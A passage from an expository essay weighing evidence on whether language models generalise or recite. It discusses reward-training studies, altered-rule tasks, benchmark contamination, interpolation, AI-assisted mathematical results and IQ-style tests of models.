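Qu's experiment also shows that it is hard to tell which skills a model has. Some models were trained on the second operation only within combinations. Before reward training, they failed almost completely at the second operation by itself. With 300 combined examples and reward training, they solved 17% to 40% of the combined problems on one attempt.

### Shortcuts that nobody taught

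In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found a more interesting kind of novelty than combining two known operations. They trained a network from scratch, so they knew everything in its training data, on puzzles in which strings of letters turn into other strings according to fixed rules. If the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". Pretraining included only single steps of this kind. In reward training, the network had to reduce long strings to one letter and was rewarded for ending on the right one. Many of the problems were too long to solve one step at a time within the permitted length.

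The network first got better at single steps. Later it began to use valid shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a", and by about the 12,500th round these were more common than single steps. It reused many of these shortcuts on other problems. On the two hardest levels, the base network solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained network could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

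Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried training the network to imitate its own successful solutions. It improved faster at first and then stopped improving. A successful solution can contain an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and imitation copies that step too. GRPO also learns from failures, where invalid steps are more common, so it makes those steps less probable. A pretrained language model with 4 billion parameters learned similar shortcuts for simplifying logic circuits, including for a type of circuit that had never required them in training.

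These shortcuts compress steps that the network could already carry out. If that means reward training added nothing fundamentally new, then much of human mathematics isn't fundamentally new either. A student who learns the quadratic formula, for example, could in principle have completed the square every time.

### Tools, teachers and the state of the dispute

Evidence from agents that use tools is weaker than it first appears. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained an agent to answer questions that required two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the base model answered 77 and the trained agent 81. They conclude that reward training expands what such agents can do, but the trained agent gained only five questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally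 likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training didn't cover, the agent gained three and lost three. *KARL* (2026) reports improvement at every number of attempts for agents that search for information, as one would expect if they had gained new abilities.

Outside help can also enable a model to solve problems on which all its own attempts fail. Cai and colleagues picked problems near the limit of what each model could solve and gave it 20 worked solutions from a teacher model in each of three rounds, before continuing with reward training. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. Some of the gain came from the teacher's solutions. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*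 (2026) attributes new abilities more generally to the combination of reward with search, interaction or new information, rather than to reinforcement learning itself. By that standard, AlphaZero's strength also came from a combination, because the program used reward and searched ahead through possible moves.

Reward training now appears able to take a model beyond its base model's abilities, contrary to an early claim that it never does. Short training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. Longer or better-designed training can produce shortcuts and combinations of abilities that the base model almost never finds, but the model needs occasional success or outside help at the start. Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, often on artificial tasks. Much larger models have since proved open conjectures, but a proof alone doesn't show whether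 the base model would have found it given enough attempts.

### Whether trial and error is induction

Paul Graham's spam filter learned from mail that other people had sent. A model trained with reward produces much of its own evidence, because what it can learn depends on which answers it tries. An agent that runs a program or changes a setting can also observe the effect, which is the sort of evidence Pearl says passive records lack.

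Reward training also resembles Popper's method more closely than pretraining does. The model proposes a complete solution, and a checker rejects it if it is wrong. If learning stopped there, a follower of Popper could reasonably call it conjecture and refutation. But the rewards also change parameters that the model will use on problems it has never attempted. This step is inductive, even though the model generated the evidence itself, because success on the old problems doesn't guarantee success on the new ones.

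Models trained by reward sometimes fail to generalize to new cases. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used reward training on a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model then solved puzzles with more numbers and puzzles whose solutions had a structure it hadn't seen before. It did well on balanced solutions such as (a + b) × (c − d), but still had trouble with right-nested ones such as a − (b × (c + d)).

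Even AlphaZero relied on induction. The rules of Go determine who wins from any position if both sides play perfectly, so in principle a player could deduce the best move. In practice there are far too many positions for that, so AlphaZero had to judge new positions based on the games it had already played.

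## Telling memorised skill from general ability

A correct answer can come from a general procedure or from memory. One way to tell them apart is to change the question so that the procedure still works but the remembered answer is wrong.

In ordinary base 10, 46 + 37 is 83. Base 9 has no digit for nine, so we carry at nine instead of ten. In the right-hand column, 6 + 7 makes thirteen, which is one nine with four left over, so we write 4 and carry 1. In the left-hand column, 4 + 3 + 1 makes eight, so the answer is 84. Anyone who understands carrying can work this out, if slowly, but a system that has only memorised many base-10 sums will answer 83.

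### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 tasks with altered versions of this kind and gave them to four models of the time. A model might fail just because it overlooked the new rule, so they added an easy comprehension check to each task. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one (30 follows 28). These are some of the results for GPT-4, the strongest of the four, when prompted to think step by step.

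| Task | Usual rule | Altered rule | Score, usual | Score, altered | Check, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting what a program returns | Lists start at 0 | Lists start at 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Normal setup | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Drawing logical conclusions | Mostly true premises | Premises that defy common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
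| Placing objects by compass direction | Normal map | Map turned by 180° | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |

GPT-4 usually understood the new rules but often could not apply them. The chess result is especially bad, since guessing would score 50%. But it still got more than a third of the base-9 sums right, far more than guessing would achieve, so it must have had part of a general procedure. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model.

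GPT-4's accuracy seemed to depend more on how common a rule is in human writing than on how far it departs from the usual one. The model scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use, but only 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11, which are closer to base 10. Someone who had learned to carry would have no obvious reason to find base 16 easier than base 11.

However, 16 worked examples in the prompt raised the base-9 score to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues emphasise the remaining gap, but 16 sums are far too few to teach addition from scratch. The size of the increase therefore suggests that GPT-4 already had most of what it needed to add in base 9, but used it badly without the examples.

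They didn't test people on the same tasks. They expect people could cope with the new rules given enough time. That seems right for base 9, but probably not for recognising illegal openings in an unfamiliar form of chess. Some altered tasks may also be harder in themselves. For example, a musician asked to name the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key may recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes an extra step.

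### Shuffled alphabets and improbable answers

A dispute about analogies involved tests of people as well as models. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy. Some were modelled on Raven's matrices, a well-known intelligence test, and others used strings of letters. For example, if "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", then "i j k l" should change to "i j k m".

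Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell replied by shuffling the alphabet. If the prompt gives an alphabet with k and m swapped, "i j m l k n", then "i j m l" should change to "i j m k". People still did well on these problems, while the scores of GPT-3 and its successors, including GPT-4, dropped sharply. Webb and colleagues answered that a shuffled alphabet also requires the model to keep track of each letter's position, which language models do poorly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it could solve the altered problems too. This is a good answer to the charge that the model didn't understand the analogy, because it still had to work out what the code should do, although it needed a tool for problems that people could solve without one.

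In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues kept the rule the same and varied how probable the right answer was. One task was to decode a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "stay" becomes "fgnl". The procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were likely sentences and 13% when they were unlikely ones. It was partly guessing what someone would have written, which is a poor way to apply an exact rule. McCoy's team later tested o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length. It was much more accurate than GPT-4 but still sensitive to probability, with accuracy ranging from 47% on the least probable messages to 92% on the most probable.

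Reward training doesn't necessarily stop models from relying on memorised facts. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes a test in which two small reward-trained models had to reason from made-up rules that contradicted those facts. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model. In their written reasoning, the models reverted to the memorised facts.

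Larger and newer models are also imperfect at reasoning from false premises. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) put open-ended "what if" questions to six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. All six fell well short of full marks, though they did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others. However, answering these questions requires working out long chains of consequences, which is difficult for anyone, so the low scores are weaker evidence of reciting than a drop in score between two versions of the same sum.

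### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles, changing the puzzles' size instead of their rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

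Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium size. Beyond a certain size, both kinds failed completely, and the reasoning models wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, although the length limit allowed more. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle that takes only eleven. The Apple team suggested that larger river-crossing puzzles may be rare on the internet.

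Alex Lawsen wrote a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus as an author. He pointed out that the models had to write out every move, which for the tallest towers would exceed the limit on their output. The Apple team had also counted models as failing some river-crossing puzzles that were impossible, because six or more pairs of people can't get across under the rules in a boat that holds three. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves, models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks.

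These objections explain only part of the collapse. The models were already failing at ten disks, where 1,023 moves at ten tokens each would take about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit of 64,000. Small slips might explain more. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has a 36% chance of completing ten disks without a mistake and almost no chance of completing fifteen. A person writing out a thousand moves by hand would also make mistakes. The total failure therefore shows that the models couldn't carry out the procedure reliably or notice when they had gone wrong, but not that they lacked the procedure. The eleven-move puzzle is better evidence for Apple's view, since neither output limits nor accumulated slips can explain a failure after four moves.

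### Contamination

Researchers alter tasks partly because of contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data. If a benchmark's questions and answers are on the internet, they will probably end up in the training text even if nobody means to cheat. Held-out test data protect against this only if the developers have kept them out of training.

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training text for long runs of words that also occur in the test. This misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders usually can't do it because companies keep their training data secret. Instead, they can give a model the first half of a question and see if it produces the second half word for word. They can also compare its scores on questions published before and after the developers collected the training text, though the newer questions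 may be harder.

Yonatan Oren and colleagues devised a more elegant test in 2023. It compares the probability a model gives to a benchmark file as published with the probabilities it gives to copies with the questions shuffled. If the original order is arbitrary and the model has never seen the file, the published version is no more likely than any other to get the highest probability. So if it gets a higher probability than all of 999 random shuffles, either the model has seen the file or a 1-in-1,000 coincidence has occurred. The test can detect contamination only if the model saw the questions in their published order, so it can't rule contamination out.

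Some benchmark designers keep their questions private. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, remarks that this makes it hard for outsiders to judge what the scores mean.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Another commenter in that discussion claims more broadly that language models are good at interpolation but can't extrapolate. Interpolation fills in gaps between known cases, and extrapolation goes beyond them. If we know what a shop charges for boxes of 10 and 20 screws, estimating the price of a box of 15 is interpolation, while estimating the price of a box of 5,000 is extrapolation.

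When each case has more than one measurement, the standard definition of interpolation uses the convex hull of the training points. For points on a flat sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all of them. A new point inside the hull is an interpolation, and one outside it is an extrapolation.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that by this definition, modern networks nearly always extrapolate. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose there are 100 training examples, each with 100 unrelated measurements. A new example can be inside the hull only if it breaks no record, high or low, on any measurement. It is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking on a given measurement, and two of those places are records, so the chance of breaking neither is 99/101. For all 100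 measurements, the chance is

(99/101)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 14%

The true chance of being inside the hull is lower still, because an unusual *combination* of ordinary measurements can also put a point outside it. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to be inside only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training examples. For 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion examples, and the small photographs in CIFAR10 have 3,072 dimensions, one for each number in a photograph.

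The interpolation claim could instead be about the network's representation of the photographs rather than their raw pixels. Balestriero and colleagues tested this too, using a network already trained on ImageNet that represents each photograph with 512 numbers. With 10 of these numbers, chosen at random, 92% of the CIFAR test images were inside the hull of the training images. With 20 numbers, 21% were inside, and with 30, none were.

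Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) disagrees, concluding in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* that typical networks do interpolate. He found that most test examples lie inside the hull in the networks' last hidden layer. He also found that a network's accuracy on an example depended more on how close the example was to the training data than on whether it was inside the hull.

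These results conflict less than they seem to, because a point can be outside the hull and still be very close to the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that this can happen even in two dimensions. For example, if points lie on a circle, each is outside the hull of the others, however close its neighbours are. Balestriero and colleagues and Bonnasse-Gahot do agree that hull membership is a poor guide to how well a network generalises.

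In the same discussion on Leiter Reports, Cameron Buckner doubts that the contrast is still useful. Nobody can say exactly what is inside the range of a training set that includes much of the internet, and he thinks interpolation is a strained explanation of induction heads, which can continue patterns that were not in their training data. He would rather ask whether a network carries out an identifiable algorithm, and whether it uses a systematic model of the world to produce answers. These are better questions because researchers can test them by intervening on the network.

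But many people who say that models only interpolate mean that models can only recombine what people have already done, which is not a claim about hulls. The commenter who said that models can't extrapolate gave original proofs as an example. He saw no evidence that models could produce them, and no reason to expect it.

### The Erdős problems

An unsolved mathematics problem seems like a good test of this claim, because nobody has published an answer for the model to remember, but it can be hard to find out whether a problem is unsolved. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. "Open" on this list means roughly that someone has searched for a published solution and not found one. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten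 problems that the site had not marked as solved.

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia on all 700 problems marked open in December 2025. The agent's own checker passed 212 of its answers, and mathematicians could grade 200 of those.

| Result | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a misread or badly stated problem | 50 |
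| Correct, with a solution the agent found in the literature | 5 |
| Correct, but already in the literature without the agent citing it | 3 |
| Correct and apparently new, for all or part of the problem | 5 |

None of the five new results would have made a research paper by itself, and some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

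For the three rediscoveries, the researchers read the agent's reasoning and found no sign that it had looked up the published solutions. But the agent might have learned them in pretraining, a risk the researchers call "subconscious plagiarism". One of the three problems is nearly identical to a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the Mathematical Olympiad. Kevin Barreto, who was partly responsible for GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to four other Erdős problems, says those solutions closely follow earlier human arguments.

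The early Erdős results therefore fit the view that models recombine known techniques. They also show that contamination isn't limited to benchmarks. A computer check can establish that a proof is correct, but not that its idea is new.

### The mathematics of 2026

The results soon became harder to describe this way. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a much more important conjecture of Erdős, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number could grow only slightly faster than n. The model's counterexample uses algebraic number theory, and many mathematicians thought the method was novel enough for a top journal.

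In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of related results, from about 4,000 problems that its model had attempted. Within days, the company withdrew three over a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu also describes a checking program that examined 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in each that the company's own model had missed. The collection is still better evidence of generality than any single proof, because it covers many problems and OpenAI reported how many the model attempted. The model made publishable progress on about one problem in eleven, counting each group as one problem. Few mathematicians could do that across so many areas, though most would never attempt 4,000 problems.

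Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis implies that the prime numbers stray very little from their expected distribution. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked all 175,187 files of the computer-readable proof with two independent programs and found no errors.

Alpöge contributed a lot. He had been preparing for this problem since he was a student and had seen two quite different ideas work together in a simplified setting. He steered the search towards a realistic setting that resembled the simplified one. The proof was modelled on Sergei Stepanov's argument for a related hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. That argument relies on functions that equal zero several times over at the same point, which have no obvious counterpart for whole numbers.

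Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, which are known operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested chaining about √X of them, where X is the length of the sum over primes that the proof has to control. For a sum up to a million, that means about a thousand lifts. Alpöge singles out this suggestion as one that would astonish other mathematicians. He also says he has little mastery of some of the mathematics involved, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

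Most of the methods in the proof were already known. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists theta lifts, Galois representations and Iwasawa-type bounds, all of which number theorists already used, and Rubinstein's guide to the proof includes a census of the published results behind it. Proofs by people also build on published results, and nobody had found this combination in more than 160 years. If Claude's recombining of known methods counts as interpolation, then interpolation is no longer much of a limit. Another commenter on Leiter Reports, who thinks models only interpolate, accepts this because he thinks most human science is interpolation too.

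It is harder to say how much of the achievement was Claude's. An expert chose the direction, so the proof doesn't show that Claude would have reached it alone. It is also unclear what anyone has understood so far. McBurnett (2026) says in *After the heroes* that no human has read the whole proof, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

### Extending a known method

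The search for elliptic curves of high rank is a clearer case of AI taking an existing method further. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its infinite families of solutions in fractions. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record took 18 years to reach 29. In August 2026, Alpöge and Ava Howell used Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within a few days. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reports that they used a fairly simple prompt, though both know the field well.

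Since then, people using AI have searched roughly 10 billion billion curves and found three of rank at least 32. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that all the new curves came from a technique Elkies introduced in 2006, which involves slicing a particular surface in the right way. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist, has found several other suitable surfaces, but the approach is the same. Mathematicians would most like to know whether ranks have an upper limit. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the record curves, thinks this will take a new idea, and his collaborator Lewis Combes sees no sign that any person or computer has one.

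### What new results show about generality

A new and correct result rules out the simplest form of memorising, in which the model copies a stored answer, but it doesn't by itself show general ability. Liu recalls that in 1996 a program called EQP settled a question about Robbins algebras that had been open since the 1930s. EQP searched through equations and could do nothing else, so nobody took it for a general intelligence.

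Today's models differ from EQP mainly in their breadth. The same kind of model can work on number theory and geometry, write the computer code for a search and explain the result in English. This breadth is hard to explain if each success comes from a separate store of remembered answers. But mathematics suits these systems unusually well, because a computer can check many of the answers, both when developers train a model with rewards and when the model searches for a proof. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence about work where good answers are hard to tell from bad ones.

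The model is also often only part of the system that succeeds. Liu reports that GPT-6 Astra could not find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known result in algebraic geometry, even with an expert's guidance. Pharos, which Liu helped to develop, then found one in 20 hours using the same model and no human help. Pharos is a harness, which is software that feeds a model inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. It organises copies of the model rather like a research group. The model must have been capable of the individual steps, but it needed the harness to put them together.

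These results also don't show how much experience a model needs before it can do something new, which matters most on Chollet's definition of intelligence. Claude had presumably read far more number theory than any person could before it suggested a chain of √X theta lifts.

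## Human intelligence tests given to machines

Preparation can inflate exam results for people as well as machines. Psychologists developed intelligence tests to estimate a broader ability from a person's answers to many short, varied problems. Researchers now give the same kinds of problems to machines.

According to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025), the first standardised intelligence test was the Binet-Simon scale of the early twentieth century. It gave each child a "mental age", the age at which a typical child does equally well. In 1912 William Stern divided mental age by actual age to get the intelligence quotient, or IQ. An eight-year-old who does as well as a typical ten-year-old has a ratio of 1.25, written as an IQ of 125. The ratio works badly for adults, because forty-year-olds don't reason twice as well as twenty-year-olds. It would be absurd for a language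 model, because a two-year-old model that did as well as a typical twenty-year-old would have an IQ of 1,000.

### How an IQ score is made

Modern tests compare people with others of the same age instead. The publisher first gives the test items to a norming sample, a large group of people chosen to represent the population. For each age group, the publisher calculates the mean score and the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the mean. A raw score x then becomes

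IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − mean) / (standard deviation)

Suppose a thirty-year-old gets 52 items right, and her age group has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 8. Her score is 12 points, or 1.5 standard deviations, above the mean, so her IQ is 100 + 15 × 1.5 = 122.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, she scored higher than about 93% of her age group. Real tests use the same principle but convert several subtest scores separately before combining them.

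An IQ score depends on the comparison group. If people in their seventies had a mean of 34 and a standard deviation of 9, the same 52 correct answers would give a seventy-five-year-old an IQ of 130. For this reason, *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), which used a Japanese version of a standard IQ test, warns against interpreting IQs and raw scores in the same way when comparing younger and older people.

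An IQ is therefore a position within a group, and a language model doesn't belong to any of the groups. We could still put a model's 52 correct answers into the formula for thirty-year-olds and get 122.5, which would correctly mean that the model got more items right than about 93% of thirty-year-olds would. But people usually want to infer more from an IQ, such as how well someone would cope with a difficult course. The evidence for such inferences comes from studies of people, and a machine may have reached the same answers in a very different way.

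### Fluid and crystallised ability

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale is the most widely used IQ test for adults. Its fourth edition has ten main subtests in four groups: verbal comprehension (such as defining words), perceptual reasoning (such as completing visual patterns), working memory (such as repeating digits backwards) and processing speed.

Most major IQ tests now follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, describes as a hierarchy with three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a list of words. The middle level contains a smaller number of broad abilities, such as memory and processing speed, and the top level is a single general factor. Psychologists developed this model by studying which test scores tend to correlate in large groups of people.

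Two of the broad abilities matter most here. Fluid ability is the capacity to solve new problems without relying on learned content, for example to work out which shape completes an unfamiliar pattern. Crystallised ability is the capacity to use acquired knowledge and practised skill, for example to explain what "reluctant" means.

Whether an item tests fluid or crystallised ability depends on how much the test-taker has practised similar items. A pattern puzzle tests fluid ability in someone who has never seen one, but comes closer to testing crystallised ability in someone who has practised ten thousand. Psychologists can usually ignore this because most people have had little practice, but a language model may have been trained on a great many similar puzzles.

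### Construct validity

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is named after. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from reliability (how consistent the scores are) and ecological validity (how well the scores carry over to real situations). For example, a bathroom scale can give consistent readings for the same person without being a valid measure of height.

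Jung and colleagues tested whether three questionnaires designed for people, on sexism, racism and morality, were valid for 17 language models. The models' answers were fairly consistent when the researchers reworded the questions slightly, but much less so when they reversed the order of the answer options. Scores on different questionnaires were related in the way theory predicts for people. But the scores didn't predict how the models behaved when they wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, or gave advice on moral dilemmas. Models that scored higher for sexism or racism even tended to show less of it in these tasks.

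Attitude questionnaires are easier to answer misleadingly than intelligence tests, because nobody can solve a hard puzzle just by giving the socially acceptable answer. But the study shows that scores can fit together in the expected way yet fail to predict behaviour, so researchers have to check a human test again before using it on machines.

### Wechsler tests

In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave adapted Wechsler subtests to six models from 2024 and had clinical psychologists score the answers. The researchers left out subtests that require drawing or moving objects, so they could not measure processing speed.

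The models' scores varied widely across abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145 for verbal comprehension, higher than 99.9% of people, but 81 for perceptual reasoning, at about the 10th percentile. The other five models all scored below the 1st percentile for perceptual reasoning, although several reached the maximum of 150 for working memory.

The high scores are less impressive than they look. A person repeating a list of digits has to hold them in mind after hearing them, whereas a model still has the whole list in its input. The Wechsler lists stop at nine digits because few people can manage more, so Galatzer-Levy and colleagues had to write lists of up to 1,600 items to find the limits of newer models.

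Vocabulary tests have a similar problem. People find rare words harder because they seldom meet them, so knowing many suggests that a person learns well from limited exposure. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote a test of 184 words, most of them uncommon, and found that models did about equally well however rare the word was. A model trained on a large share of the internet has seen even rare words many times, so the test doesn't show how well the model learns from a few examples.

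These lists and words were part of a new test, the AIQ Benchmark, which has 428 items in nine subtests. The researchers scored models relative to other models, which are a suitable comparison group, but the scores don't show how a model compares with people. The odds of a correct answer grew more than fiftyfold between Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the older model had a 50% chance of getting an item right, the newer one would have a chance of about 98%.

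One pair of subtests helps explain the low perceptual scores. In both, the model had to work out the weights of shapes from balanced scales, using the same underlying equations, but one described the scales in words and the other showed pictures of them. Successive models came close to mastering the written version but improved much more slowly on the pictures. They made even less progress at spotting what was missing from an image.

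Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suspect a fundamental limit in the models' architecture, but accept that a shortage of visual training data could also be responsible. In either case, a model that can solve the equations from a written description can do the reasoning, so a low score on the pictures is better evidence of weak visual perception than of weak reasoning.

### Matrices, hidden tokens and card sorting

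In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) compared ten models from 2025 with people on their NeuroCognition benchmark. The benchmark has three tests, each with a text and an image version.

The first test was based on Raven's matrices. The test-taker sees a three-by-three grid with the last cell missing and must work out what belongs there. In the text version, the cells contain strings of characters, and the rule might be that the number of vowels goes up by one in each column. Nine people, choosing from eight options, were right 43% of the time. GPT-5 scored 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56% and Grok 4 Fast scored 69%.

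There were only nine human scores, and judging by how much they varied, the true average for similar people could easily be anywhere from 30% to 56%, so only Grok's lead over the human average is convincing. Scores also depended on the format. When the test-takers had to write the missing string themselves, people scored 44%, Claude dropped to 38.5%, Grok dropped to 55.5%, and GPT-5 rose to 60.5%.

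On the picture matrices, people in an earlier study averaged 81%. Qwen3-VL, the best of the ten models, averaged 49% over the seven types of pattern, and GPT-5 averaged 28%. Guessing would score 12.5%. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that pictures are a problem for models but not for people. However, their text and picture matrices were different puzzles, so the models may have scored differently because of the format or because of the puzzles' difficulty. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) cites a better comparison, in which leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a Raven-style test when given written descriptions of the same problems.

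In the second test, a token is hidden in one of several boxes. The test-taker opens boxes until it turns up, and it then moves to a box that has never held it before. The test ends once the token has been in every box. The harder version has 12 boxes and two kinds of token. The score is

(tokens found / total tokens) × (1 − avoidable errors / valid guesses)

Avoidable errors include opening an empty box more than once while searching for the same token. Someone who finds every token in 60 guesses, 6 of which are avoidable errors, scores 0.9.

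The third test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The test-taker matches cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies, and learns after each attempt only whether the match was correct. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. The score for each rule is 5 divided by the number of attempts needed, so someone who needs 8 attempts scores 0.625. The harder version adds background colour as a fourth possible rule.

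Models always had a record of their earlier moves. Eleven people took both tests with and without such a record. These are the average scores on the harder versions.

| Test and format | People, no record | People, with record | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tokens, text | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Hidden tokens, image | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
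| Hidden tokens, both | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Card sorting, text | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Card sorting, image | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.08 |

The best models matched or beat people when the tests were given as text. Most fell far behind when the tests were given as images, though GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro still sorted cards as well as people did. People did about equally well in both formats.

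Haznitrama and colleagues argue that people and models fail at different parts of the hidden-token test. People's mistakes came mostly from forgetting which boxes they had opened, and they made almost none when they could see a record. The models always had the record but still made mistakes, which the researchers attribute to the models' difficulty using information they already have.

This explanation fits some of the weaker models, such as GLM 4.5V, which scored only 0.54 on the harder text version. It fits GPT-5 less well, because its score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the images came with text. The text contained no extra information about the boxes, so GPT-5 could evidently use the information once it could read it. Many of the errors on images were also more basic than losing track. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 made 83 of its 144 guesses at positions with no box.

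The failures on card sorting look more like a lack of flexibility. In the easier text version, feedback showed which rules were wrong, but Qwen3-VL still chose one of them on 73% of the turns where it could make that mistake. The same model did best on the picture matrices, so a good score on one test was a poor predictor of the score on the other.

The same model could also get very different scores on the same test. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three runs of the easier image version of the hidden-token test, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so a single run could have made it look either good or very bad at the test.

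The human samples are the study's main weakness. The volunteers were all between 18 and 31, and groups of 9 or 11 are too small and too narrow in age to serve as a norming sample. The comparison can show large differences, such as Grok's 0.01 against 0.96, but not whether GPT-5 is slightly better or worse than a typical adult at sorting cards. Haznitrama and colleagues acknowledge that a test standardised on one population needs new validation for another, and that even a model that matched people on all three tests would not necessarily think as people do.

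### A Definition of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses human intelligence research more ambitiously. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus, who denies that current systems have general intelligence, and Kevin McGrew, a leading researcher on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model.

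They based ten abilities on that model and made each worth 10% of the total. A system that fully met the definition would score 100%.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern | 0% | 7% |
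| Working memory | Reverse a short list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Mentally rotate a shape | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3% | 3% |
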